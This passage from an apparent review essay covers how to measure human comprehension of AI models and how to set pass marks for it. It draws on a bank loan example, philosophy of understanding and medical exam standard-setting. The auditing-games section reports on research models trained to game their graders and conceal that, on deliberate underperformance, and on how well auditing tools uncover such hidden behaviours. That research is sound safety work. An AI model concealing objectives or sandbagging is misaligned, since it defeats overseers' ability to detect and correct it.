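|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Three loan officers | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All five | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

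Engineer A does not know where the model fails and Engineer B does not know what would reverse a decision, but each knows what the other is missing, so they know all five items when they pool their knowledge. The loan officers together know no more than loan officer A, who already knows everything the other two know.

A pooled score is accurate only if the team can recognise which member is right, and teams don't always do so. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2026) gave explanations of AI systems to eight focus groups and 12 individuals. The groups could reason together but relied heavily on social dynamics, while people working alone found it easier to concentrate but had nobody to discuss the explanations with. If a confident member can talk the others out of a correct answer, the team may do worse than its best member. An examiner can check for this by having the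 team answer the questions jointly instead of adding up what its members know.

### Training the inspectors

A bank can raise its loan officers' score by training them. If all three learned to work out the model's output for a new case, their mean score would rise from 0.47 to 0.67, passing a threshold of 0.6 without any change to the model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested whether discussing explanations with a chatbot improves comprehension. They showed explanations of image classifiers to 60 people who were not experts in AI, in three groups of 20. One group could then discuss the explanations with a chatbot the researchers had trained for the purpose, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third read about the explanations on their own. Tests before and after showed that comprehension improved most in the group with the specially trained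 chatbot, even though the classifiers and the original explanations stayed the same.

The tutor can also teach inspectors false things. The researchers used a program to keep false statements out of the chatbot's training data, but it was only 79.5% accurate, so it misjudged about one statement in five. An inspector who learns something false from a tutor may be more confident than one who learned nothing.

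Training makes it harder to say which population a score describes. A score from loan officers after a one-day course applies only to loan officers who have taken that course. If the course lasts a year, the bank has in effect tested specialists. Training can also be too narrow. Officers who memorise the answers to the five items would score 1.0 but might be unable to answer a sixth question. New cases and differently worded questions would help reveal this.

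The alternative is to adapt the model and its explanations to the people. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. The explanation helps only someone who knows what "character" means here. They therefore ask people to rate their understanding of each input, and build a model from inputs that are both informative and well understood. The raters should come from the audience for the explanations, since a medical term that is clear to a doctor may mean nothing to a patient. In this first trial, however, the researchers did not restrict the raters to such an audience.

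In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), participants compared explanations from models built this way with explanations from models that used only the most informative inputs, and preferred the first kind more often than chance would predict. When they rated explanations separately, the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. Neither result shows that participants understood the models better, because both the choice of inputs and the evaluation relied on people's own judgements.

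### Teams looking for a hidden objective

Auditing games give inspectors something specific to discover about a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was graded and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, access to a model's outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

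Success in such a game depends on both who is on the team and what the team can examine. It also shows only that the team understood one item, though that item could matter more than all the others to a company deciding whether to release the model.

A team that has learned the answer cannot play the same game again, so researchers need new people each time they want to compare tools. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if a second language model judged any guess to be right.

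With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the model reported faults it did not have and the agent followed these false leads. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the tested model had been trained.

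These scores are generous in one respect, since an inspector who makes ten guesses and gets one right may not know which one. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have far surpassed, so AI auditors can probably do better now against the same targets.

Like human inspectors, the agent can miss the answer even when a tool reveals relevant information. One tested model became much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had access to summaries that described this directly, but it misread the enthusiasm as an attempt to please the user and missed the behaviour. In another case, it saw evidence about the format of programming problems but never worked out that the model was cheating on tests of its code.

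### AI systems in place of people

An agent needs to respond as a person would when it stands in for loan officers in a comprehension test, but not when it looks for hidden behaviours.

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 38 people with 38 responses from each of two language models, GPT-4o and a smaller Mistral model. The task was to decide which of two iris species a flower belonged to, given its measurements and the average measurements of each species. The people and models also received either an explanation from LIME, a set of similar flowers, or no explanation. They then rated the explanation, or the lack of one, on five qualities, including understandability and trustworthiness.

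The people and both language models gave significantly different ratings when there was no explanation. Seeing an explanation also made a significant difference to people's accuracy, but not to GPT-4o's. GPT-4o probably relied on the measurements, or on training data about the dataset, which is very well known. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that the explanations were useless. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet replace human judges.

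Counting 38 responses from one model as 38 inspectors is also a problem. The F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them. For ratings of understandability, it was 23 among the people and 5,385 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's responses must have been almost identical within each condition. Collecting them was more like asking one inspector the same questions 38 times. The responses cannot show how comprehension varies across a population, and the lowest score among them would not show how the weakest loan officer would do.

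Both models are old by now, but a more capable one would not necessarily be a better stand-in for loan officers. It might need the explanation even less and make fewer of the mistakes that loan officers make. Before relying on a language model, the bank would have to give the same items to the model and a sample of loan officers and compare their answers item by item, because the two could have the same average score but get different questions wrong.

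An AI inspector might also comprehend a model that no person can. The model would still not be explainable under a definition that requires human comprehension, but the AI inspector could try to teach people what it had found. Testing those people would then show how much they had learned.

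## Philosophical accounts of how much understanding is enough

Understanding comes in degrees. An engineer may understand a bank's model better than a loan officer does, and both could still understand it better. But people also say that someone understands a model without specifying how well, and calling a model explainable is a similarly unqualified claim. A theory of understanding therefore has to include a threshold for how well a person must understand a model before the unqualified claim is true.

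Philosophers have set very different thresholds for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato seems to have thought that full *episteme*, a state close to what we now call understanding, required a grasp of the basic elements of reality. People today readily say they understand why a coffee cup spilled. Nobody understands a loan model by Plato's standard, but by the everyday standard a borrower might understand it after hearing that her debts were too high.

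### Close enough for the task

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, starts by defining maximal understanding. A person has maximal understanding of something if she knows everything about it, including its place among other things, and her knowledge is maximally well-connected. Knowledge is well-connected when a person's beliefs are based on one another in a way that reflects how the facts support and explain one another.

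Suppose a man learns four facts from four people: a sample turned blue litmus paper red, only acids do this, the sample is acidic, and the paper turned red because the sample is acidic. Each person speaks a different language. The man knows all four languages but has not yet put the facts together, so he understands little even though he knows every fact. Someone who learned the bank's five items in this way would still have a comprehension score of 1.0.

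For Kelp, a person's degree of understanding depends on how close she comes to the ideal, though he gives no formula for the distance. He starts from the ideal because he thinks theories that start from a minimum tend to set it too high. Some require a correct explanation, for example, but a person can gain understanding without one from Galileo's thought experiment about a heavy and a light weight tied together. If heavier things fell faster, the light weight should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair should also fall faster than the heavy one alone, because together they weigh more. Someone who follows this argument understands that acceleration under gravity cannot depend on mass, even though she has no theory of what it does depend on.

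On Kelp's account, a person understands something outright in a given context if she is close enough to the ideal that she would be sufficiently likely to succeed at the tasks required in that context. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, primary school teachers discussing an exam may truly say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee choosing a professor of geography would have to deny that the same person understands it.

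Kelp adds that the person only has to be someone who would probably succeed if she also had the necessary skills and favourable conditions. By this standard, a dyslexic student who knows the material but cannot show it in the usual way still counts as understanding it. So would some of the people in the study by Slack and colleagues who knew how a network worked but made arithmetic mistakes.

In the bank example, the verdict changes with the task. For simplicity, each task in the table requires only one of the five items.

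| Task | Item needed | Who understands the model outright |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the decision on a new applicant | 3. New case | Both engineers |
| Tell a refused applicant what to change | 4. Reversal | Engineer A, loan officers A and C |
| Decide when to overrule the model | 5. Failures | Engineer B |
| All of these | 3, 4 and 5 | Nobody |

Loan officer C scores 0.4 and Engineer B scores 0.8, but if the task is to advise refused applicants, C understands the model and B does not. "Close enough" therefore cannot mean scoring high enough on one scale with fixed weights. Kelp allows for this in a footnote, where passing the threshold depends on how someone approaches the ideal as well as how close she gets. In the scoring scheme, the task would have to determine both the weights and the threshold.

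Engineer B is also a harder case than the table suggests, because she could find a change that reverses a decision by trying different inputs. By Kelp's definition, she already understands the model well enough to advise applicants if she lacks only practice or time, but not if she lacks a fact about the model. An examiner would have to decide which she lacks, and a wrong answer on a test would not be enough to show this.

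It is also unclear who chooses the tasks. In an ordinary conversation, the speakers' purposes usually determine them, but the people involved with a bank's model have different purposes. A manager may only want loan officers to process applications, while a regulator wants them to notice when the model is wrong. If the manager says that the officers understand the model and the regulator says that they do not, both may be right, each in their own context. This probably describes well how people use the word "understand". But the manager and the regulator still disagree about what loan officers ought to be able to do, and Kelp's theory does not address that.

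A bank could exploit this by setting easy tasks. Kelp accepts that fairly easy multiple-choice questions may be enough when the conversation is about small children. A better approach is to take the tasks from the inspector's responsibilities. If the bank relies on its loan officers to overrule bad decisions, it can't reasonably claim that they understand the model without testing them on that task.

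### Several abilities, several thresholds

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, object to general calls for "sufficient understanding", because what people need to understand depends on who they are and what they want to achieve. They propose to describe understanding as a set of abilities, which they group into six clusters. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants, including a woman named April:

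- **Recognizing:** a hiring manager can tell that the output means April is ranked tenth.
- **Assessing:** April can judge whether her rejection was unreasonable, for instance because it relied on a protected characteristic.
- **Predicting:** a job consultant can anticipate roughly how the system will rank her.
- **Intervening:** April can change her application to improve her rank, or a developer can change the system.
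- **Explaining:** someone can give the causes of an output or describe how the system's parts produce it.
- **Designing:** someone can specify which components a system needs and how they should work together.

Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters of abilities in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top, because the higher ones tend to be more demanding. Intervening and explaining share a level. People need not acquire the abilities in this order. For example, someone may be able to explain how the system produced a ranking but know too little about the job to assess whether the ranking was appropriate. Training a neural network does not count as designing it, because the people who train it do not specify how it works, so by this standard the developers of large language models cannot design them.

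Each ability also comes in degrees, so this approach replaces the single threshold with several. Let A(s, a) be inspector s's score on a test of ability a, and let T(a) be the level that a given purpose requires. The inspector understands the model well enough for that purpose if

A(s, a) ≥ T(a) for every ability a that the purpose requires.

April only needs to assess one decision if she wants to know whether the system treated her unfairly. An auditor who checks the whole system for fairness has to assess statistics about its behaviour and also predict reliably that it will stay fair. If the auditor scores 0.9 on assessing and 0.5 on predicting, his average of 0.7 meets a single threshold of 0.7, but he fails if the purpose requires 0.7 on each. Failing him seems right, because skill at judging past decisions doesn't make up for being unable to predict what the system will do next.

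Speith and colleagues give no numbers, so somebody still has to choose each threshold. But the smaller questions are easier to answer. For example, it is easier to work out what would happen if an auditor wrongly predicted a hiring system's behaviour in one case out of ten than to say how well he should understand the system overall.

Critics of ability-based accounts argue that a person can have the abilities without understanding, or understand without having the abilities. For example, someone might repeat an explanation by rote or guess an output correctly. Speith and colleagues reply that this is not really explaining or predicting, and that an examiner can detect it by asking the person to rephrase the explanation or predict several new cases. They concede that someone may understand a system but be unable to speak about it or act on it, but they want a definition that is useful in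 practice. A hiring manager who understands why the system rejected April but cannot explain it is of little help to her.

Under Kelp's definition, that manager would count as understanding the system. This is fairer to him, but if April needs an explanation, the company should test whether he can give one.

### Whether understanding has to be true to the model

Kelp's theory requires knowledge, so false beliefs do not bring anyone closer to the ideal. He imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the ocean. She can develop the story, correct small errors in it and draw conclusions from it, but none of this helps her understand how elephants evolved. Similarly, a fluent and detailed explanation of a model could be false and so fail to help anyone understand the model.

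Philosophers of science have traditionally held that an explanation must be true. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that this requirement is too strict because nobody can give a true causal explanation of a neural network's decisions. He proposes that the field aim instead for understanding, which can rest on representations that are partly false. A subway map gets the distances between stations wrong, but passengers understand the network better because of it, as long as the lines, stations and connections are right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false. Páez calls such representations "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Whether a representation is true enough depends on its purpose.

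The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives an opposing example, in which a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when faulty wiring did, does not understand why it burned down. Páez replies that the requirement of truth holds only in simple cases like this one and becomes doubtful when people need theories and models. But the kind of error also matters. The inaccuracy of Newtonian physics is far too small to affect the engineer's account of the bridge, whereas the man is wrong about the cause of the fire. An explanation of a loan decision that names the wrong input is more like the man's mistake than the engineer's.

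Páez also goes too far in saying that true causal explanations are impossible in machine learning. If a bank tells a borrower that it would have approved her loan if her debts had been $2,000 lower, it can check this by running the model on the changed application. Researchers have also traced how an image classifier detects curves. An account of a whole large network has to simplify somewhat, but an account of one decision has much less need to.

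Critics of tools such as LIME object that the simple model computes something different from the original and sometimes gives a different output, so people get a rationalisation instead of understanding. A defender can answer that the same objection would rule out much of science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another, yet students who learn it understand gases better than before. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions are known to be false, but they remove complications and make it easier to see how a bat benefits in the long run from returning favours.

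Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and LIME's simplifications resemble them. LIME replaces a complicated calculation with a sum that people can follow. It sets the influence of minor inputs to zero, which marks them as unimportant. It uses only cases close to the one in question, which directs attention to small changes that an applicant might be able to make. In one well-known example, LIME showed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Users learned this important fact even though LIME misrepresented the classifier's calculations.

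The comparison with science is a good answer to the claim that unfaithful explanations can never produce understanding, but it is less convincing as a defence of how people use them. Physicists know that the gas law's assumptions are false and when the law fails, but a loan officer who sees a chart that gives age zero influence will probably conclude that the model ignores age. XAI methods also often rank different inputs as most important to the same decision, and these rankings cannot all be right. However, a bank can run its model as often as it likes, so it can check a simplified account much more easily than a biologist can check a model of bats.

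Páez shares some of these worries. He wants simplified models to be as faithful as possible, with their limits fully disclosed, and he warns that misleadingly simple explanations can lead to dangerous actions.

Suppose a bank tells its staff that each extra $1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's credit score by two points. This is nearly right up to $20,000 of debt, but above that the score falls much faster. A loan officer who believes the rule always holds is wrong, so she gets 0 for the item if understanding must be true. If it only has to be true enough for the bank's purposes, she gets 1 when hardly any applicants owe more than $20,000 and 0 when many do. If her understanding is compared to scientific understanding, she could get 1 for grasping a real pattern in the model's behaviour. But a physicist who understands the gas law also knows where it stops being accurate, and it seems reasonable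 to expect the same of her.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the officer knows the rule's limit. She then believes, correctly, that the rule is nearly right up to $20,000, and she gets 1 by any of these standards. An examiner can test for this by asking about one applicant who owes $15,000 and another who owes $40,000. Her score also depends on how the item is worded. If the model is a neural network, an officer who thinks it literally subtracts two points for each $1,000 may predict its behaviour well but is wrong about how it works. She should get credit for an item about the effect of debt but not for one about the calculation.

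### Whether models face a double standard

Nobody fully understands how loan officers, judges and doctors make important decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that people hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Human decisions often depend on intuition, and people invent reasons for them afterwards. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), Peters describes an experiment that other researchers have used to support this view. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected. Most did not notice, and they sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

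Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of automated decisions should resemble the reasons people give one another, which refer to beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of interpreting behaviour the intentional stance. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, illustrates it with Dennett's example of a chess computer. A person who supposes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules can predict many of its moves without knowing anything about its circuits. Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, provided that it predicts the system's behaviour at least as accurately as people's explanations predict their own behaviour.

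This comparison could supply a threshold. If colleagues who hear a loan officer's reasons can predict 70% of her later decisions, 70% would be enough for the model. However, treating people and models alike does not show that the human level is good enough. If colleagues could predict only 55% of the loan officer's decisions, the bank might conclude that she should explain herself better.

Young (2022) reports a psychological explanation of the double standard from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people mistakenly believe they understand how others make decisions. If so, the difference in standards may have begun as a mistake, though there could still be good reasons for it.

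Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants, at least for the sake of argument, that AI systems are as transparent as people, but argues that what remains hidden is more dangerous in AI. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly, are similar from person to person and are relatively safe, whereas those of AI systems vary widely and change quickly. In an extreme case that worries some researchers, an AI might decide to turn the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do. Hill's more immediate fear is that AI will find new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them.

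Hill's reasons apply more strongly to some models than to others. He accepts that the difference might disappear if a kind of AI changed as slowly as people do and people had observed it for as long as they have observed each other. A simple credit model that a bank has used for decades comes closer to this than a new neural network does. His argument therefore supports a higher threshold for unfamiliar and dangerous systems, but doesn't show how much higher.

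Peters replies instead that people who give reasons for a decision often hold themselves to those reasons afterwards. A loan officer who tells an applicant that she refused him because of his debts has committed herself to treating similar debts the same way. Even if the debts were not the real cause of the first refusal, her explanation becomes a better guide to her later decisions. An explanation from LIME has no such effect on the model. Peters claims only that this sometimes makes people more transparent than AI systems. The contrast is less clear for language models, because a reason the model gives becomes part of the text it continues and can affect its later answers in the same conversation.

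Some philosophers doubt that transparency is the right goal. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should instead help people understand why its decision is correct. This would change the information space, because an engineer could know every step that led the bank's model to refuse an applicant and still not know whether refusing him was right. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates this duty. If they are right, a bank could match the human level of predictability and still wrong an applicant by failing to consider him properly.

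### Living without a sharp line

Suppose the bank lengthens its list to 100 equally weighted items, and an engineer who knows 60 of them understands the model. She would presumably still understand it if she forgot one. But if one item never makes the difference, then someone who knows 59 also understands the model, as does someone who knows 58, and so on down to someone who knows none of them. This is a version of the ancient sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

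Someone who knows nothing about the model clearly doesn't understand it, so the argument must go wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where. Some believe that understanding begins at an exact number of items, although nobody can find out what that number is. Others believe there are borderline cases, where it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the person understands. On either view, a person who knows 90 items can clearly understand the model while a person who knows 10 does not.

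Kelp's tasks reduce this problem but do not remove it. A task can be quite precise, such as naming a change that would reverse a given refusal. But a person only has to be "sufficiently likely" to succeed, and that phrase does not distinguish a 79% chance from an 80% chance.

A threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary. Many countries let people vote at 18, although people become competent voters gradually. These countries could have chosen 17 or 19, but not 3 or 50, so the exact age is a convention limited by facts about how people mature. The same is true of comprehension thresholds. Suppose that, for some purpose, a reasonable person could defend any threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Whichever threshold the bank chooses in this range, the engineers pass with an average of 0.80 and the loan officers fail with 0.47. The choice changes the result only for the mixed panel, which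 averages 0.60.

The ends of the range are also vague, so someone could argue that 0.47 is close enough to 0.5 to count as borderline. This reduces the number of clear cases but doesn't eliminate them. The bank may choose 0.60 over 0.59 because it needs a definite number, but choosing 0.60 over 0.90 requires a reason.

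## Turning comprehension scores into a pass mark

In the bank example, the five inspectors score 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Whether the model passes depends on the rule for combining these scores, and each of these three sounds reasonable:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The mean score reaches 0.6 | The mean is 0.60 | Pass |
| At least four in five inspectors reach 0.6 | Three do | Fail |
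| Everyone knows where the model fails | One does | Fail |

The bank should choose its rule before testing anyone, because a manager who wanted the model to pass could otherwise look at the scores and then pick the first rule.

### When strength makes up for weakness

Taking the mean is a compensatory rule, because a high score can offset a low one. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) contrasts this with conjunctive rules, which require a pass in every part, and disjunctive rules, which require a pass in only one. The bank's third rule is conjunctive. Its disjunctive counterpart would require only that someone knows where the model fails, and the model would pass because Engineer B knows.

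The bank has to decide whether a high score can make up for a low one, both between items and between inspectors. One item can make up for another if a person can use one piece of knowledge in place of the other. Engineer B, for instance, could find what would reverse a decision by working out new cases. But knowing which inputs the model uses won't help loan officer A notice that it is wrong about an applicant. Letting one inspector's score make up for another's makes sense if they work together, but not if each officer handles applicants alone.

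Some examiners allow compensation only for the less important items. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a course in Nigeria on fitting hormonal contraceptive devices, where trainees had to get all of the critical steps right and at least 80% of the others. Suppose the bank treated knowing where the model fails as critical and also required three of the other four items. Engineers A and B both score 0.8, but only B would pass, because A knows the other four items but not where the model fails.

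Somebody has to decide what is critical, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) sets conditions for this in a test of how well people work with AI assistants. Among other things, a serious error must be one that would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, and that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. Such an error caps the candidate's result on the task, however good the rest of the work is. The conditions keep examiners from adding to the list whenever they find something they dislike.

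Conjunctive rules are also more sensitive to chance. An inspector who knows all five items but slips on one question in 20 will get all five right only 77% of the time. Rules that every inspector must satisfy also become harder to pass as the panel grows. If 99% of loan officers know where the model fails, there is a 95% chance that five chosen at random will all know, but only a 37% chance that a hundred will. Requiring 95% of inspectors to know where the model fails avoids this problem.

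Möltner and colleagues found a similar effect among 147 medical students who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Each exam was fairly reliable (over 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the researchers estimated that agreement between the combined pass-or-fail result and whether students truly met the standard was only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was partly because few students failed, which makes failures hard to identify accurately.

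### Comparing people with and without help

Some standards avoid an absolute mark by comparing people's performance with and without what a machine has learned. Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning in 1988, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner communicates this to people so that they perform better than they could by studying the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues, whose students met this standard with the invented chemistry rule, write it as

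C(S, E) < C(S, M(E)),

where C is the accuracy of a group of people S, E is a set of examples, and M(E) is what the machine has learned from them.

Explanations can fail this standard outright, as those of three-move strategies did in the study by Ai and colleagues. In 2025, Muggleton and colleagues applied the standard to finding faults in electrical circuits, where the best strategy is to choose the test that rules out the most possible faults. They compared people who learned from examples alone with people who also had either explanations generated with a language model or brief ones written by experts. The generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

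The ultra-strong standard can also fail a model that everyone understands. Suppose the bank's model refused anyone with debts over $20,000. Loan officers might work this out from a few past decisions, so showing them the rule would not improve their accuracy. But a complicated model could pass if seeing it raised their accuracy from 10% to 20%. The result also depends on the task people are given. If the officers had to predict which borrowers would repay, instead of what the model would decide, learning exactly how a bad model works could make them less accurate.

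Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, measure the size of the improvement. They start with a target, which can be a person or a simple model, whose error on some task is e. If the target's error after receiving information is e′, the procedure that supplied the information is δ-interpretable when

e′ ≤ δ · e.

A smaller δ is better, and a procedure that can satisfy the formula only with a δ above 1 has made the target worse. In the one human example, an engineer at a semiconductor factory saw a short list of rules learned from data on 8,926 wafers, worked out that something was wrong with the gas flows, and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the share outside it fell from 20% to 19%, which gives a δ of 19/20, or 0.95.

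This shows that the rules were useful, but not how much of the model the engineer understood. One rule may have been enough to point him to the gas flows, and there was no comparison group to rule out that the yield would have risen anyway. The ratio also depends heavily on the starting error. A reduction of one percentage point gives a δ of 0.98 if the error starts at 50%, but 0.5 if it starts at 2%. The formula also allows the information to be a list of answers, which would bring δ to zero without teaching anyone how the model works. Dhurandhar and colleagues deliberately define interpretability without requiring human understanding, so these are mainly objections to using their measure as a test of comprehension. Anyone who used it that way would still have to decide how small δ must be.

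### How much complexity a user can tolerate

Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, gives each user a tolerable complexity and calculates how well they will understand an explanation from how complex it is. For an if-then rule with k conditions on f different inputs, the complexity is

ω = (k/f)(k − 1).

A rule with one condition has a complexity of 0, and a rule with four conditions on four different inputs has a complexity of 3. If b is the complexity that a user can tolerate, then one of Porcedda's two formulas for how well the user understands the explanation is

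U = exp(−(ω/(3b))²).

When the complexity ω equals the user's tolerance b, U is exp(−1/9), or about 0.89. The other formula, 1 − tanh²(ω/(3b)), gives about 0.90.

The figure of about 0.9 therefore comes from the 3 in the formulas, which Porcedda chose to meet a requirement for roughly that value at this point. With a 2 in place of the 3, the first formula would give 0.78. Porcedda reports no experiment that supports either number and does not estimate b for any user, but calls for studies of how people manage complexity. Researchers could define b as the complexity at which a user can reproduce 90% of the behaviour that an explanation describes, and then measure it. But this would make 0.9 correct by definition, without showing that 90% is enough for any purpose.

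When there are several explanations, Porcedda combines their scores so that the total is never lower than the best one. In the main example, a system that recommends educational resources, one explanation scores 0.81. This score reflects how accurate the system remains when it uses only its most important inputs, so it doesn't depend on anyone's understanding. The total is at least 0.81 even for a user who can't understand a single rule, so the system would meet a threshold of 0.8 before anyone had tested a user.

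### Asking judges to set the mark

The simplest way to set a pass mark for an exam is to fix a percentage in advance. According to *Three controversies over item disclosure in medical licensure examinations*, South Korea's medical licensing exam has a pass mark of 60% however hard the questions are, so fewer people pass when the questions are harder. The bank's threshold of 0.6 has the same weakness.

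The Angoff method, which dates from 1971, adjusts the mark to the questions. Judges imagine a barely competent candidate and estimate the chance that this person would get each item right. The average of their estimates is the pass mark. Suppose the bank's judges think about a barely competent inspector and arrive at these estimates:

| Item | Judges' estimate | Share of inspectors who know it |
|---|---|---|
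| 1. Inputs | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2. Direction | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3. New case | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4. Reversal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5. Failures | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The mark is 0.64, so the model now fails on the mean. If the bank instead applies the mark to each inspector, an inspector needs four of the five items to pass, because 0.64 of five is 3.2. Only the engineers pass, and the bank still has to decide what share of its inspectors must pass.

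The mark does rise when the questions get easier. If the bank replaced the item on failures with one that the judges rated at 0.9, the mark would rise to 0.74. But the bank can still help the model pass by splitting an item. Splitting the item on inputs into three parts, as before, raises the inspectors' mean to 5/7, or about 0.71. If the judges estimate 0.9 for each part, the mark also rises to 5/7, so the model passes. This works because all the inspectors know the inputs, while the judges expected only 90% of barely competent people to know them. Splitting any item on which the inspectors beat the judges' estimate will help the model in the same way.

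The estimate of 0.4 for failures means that a barely competent inspector probably doesn't know where the model fails, but loan officers need to know this to overrule bad decisions. The judges may have described what weak officers typically know instead of what the job requires. They might do better if the bank first listed the tasks a competent officer must be able to do, as Kelp's account of understanding would suggest.

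A barely competent person is hard to describe. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, told their judges to imagine a student whose knowledge is "sufficient for borderline pass". This description is circular, because the judges' task was to decide what a borderline pass should be.

### How far judges disagree

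Kassab and colleagues asked ten faculty members at a medical school to rate the same 120 questions. The judges had trained together, but their pass marks ranged from 59.2% to 81.2%, with a mean of 69.1%. Five language models given the same task produced pass marks between 66.2% and 72.2%, with a mean of 68.9%. The models' marks were closer together than the faculty members' marks, but this doesn't show that they were better, since the models could all be wrong about borderline students in the same way.

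Averaging several judges' pass marks helps, but panels disagree too. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025) divided 12 dental specialists into two panels that were similar in experience, gender and specialism. The panels had the same training and discussed their ratings. For the same 20 multiple-choice questions, one panel set a median pass mark of 49.75% and the other 66.12%. Their pass marks for short-answer questions were closer, at 51.75% and 58.00%, and did not differ significantly.

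Differences between institutions can be just as large. *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools* (Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues, 2016) compared the marks that schools set on shared questions. The highest and lowest were 14.5 percentage points apart in one year and 25.0 in the next, though the middle half of the schools fell within about six points of one another. Schools that set high marks in the first year tended to do so again in the second, so the differences were not just noise. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* (Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2018) found that nine schools set marks between 50% and 60% on 49 shared questions. The schools' judges overestimated how well borderline students would do on hard questions and underestimated how well they would do on easy ones. One school rated 39 of the 49 questions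 at exactly 50%.

Panels sometimes agree. *Consistency between inter-institutional panels using a three-level Angoff-standard setting in licensure tests* reports that two panels from independent dental schools in Sweden rated the same questions similarly. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, however, a single panel for the Korean medical licensing exam lowered its pass mark from 67.8% to 61.9% over five rounds, a difference of 19 questions out of 320.

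Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Insights into the Angoff method* that nobody knows the true mark that separates competent people from incompetent ones, so nobody can check a panel's mark against it. They cite an estimate that it would take at least 87 randomly chosen judges to be 95% sure of setting a mark within one question of the right one. In their own simulations, about 15 judges with mixed expertise were usually enough, but they had to assume that a true mark exists and that judges' errors scatter evenly around it. Even then, agreement among a panel's judges explained only about 5% of the variation in the accuracy of their mark.

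If two panels at the bank differed by as much as the dental panels did on multiple-choice questions, one might set a mark of 0.56 and the other 0.72. The inspectors' mean of 0.60 would pass under the first and fail under the second. With the Angoff method, the bank's judges have to give reasons for a mark item by item, which is better than picking 0.6 because it sounds right, but another panel wouldn't have to accept their mark.

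### Too few inspectors and too few questions

Even with an agreed mark, the verdict depends on who happens to take the test. Suppose the bank tests 100 randomly chosen loan officers and 60 of them pass. The 95% interval for the share of all its officers who would pass is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10,

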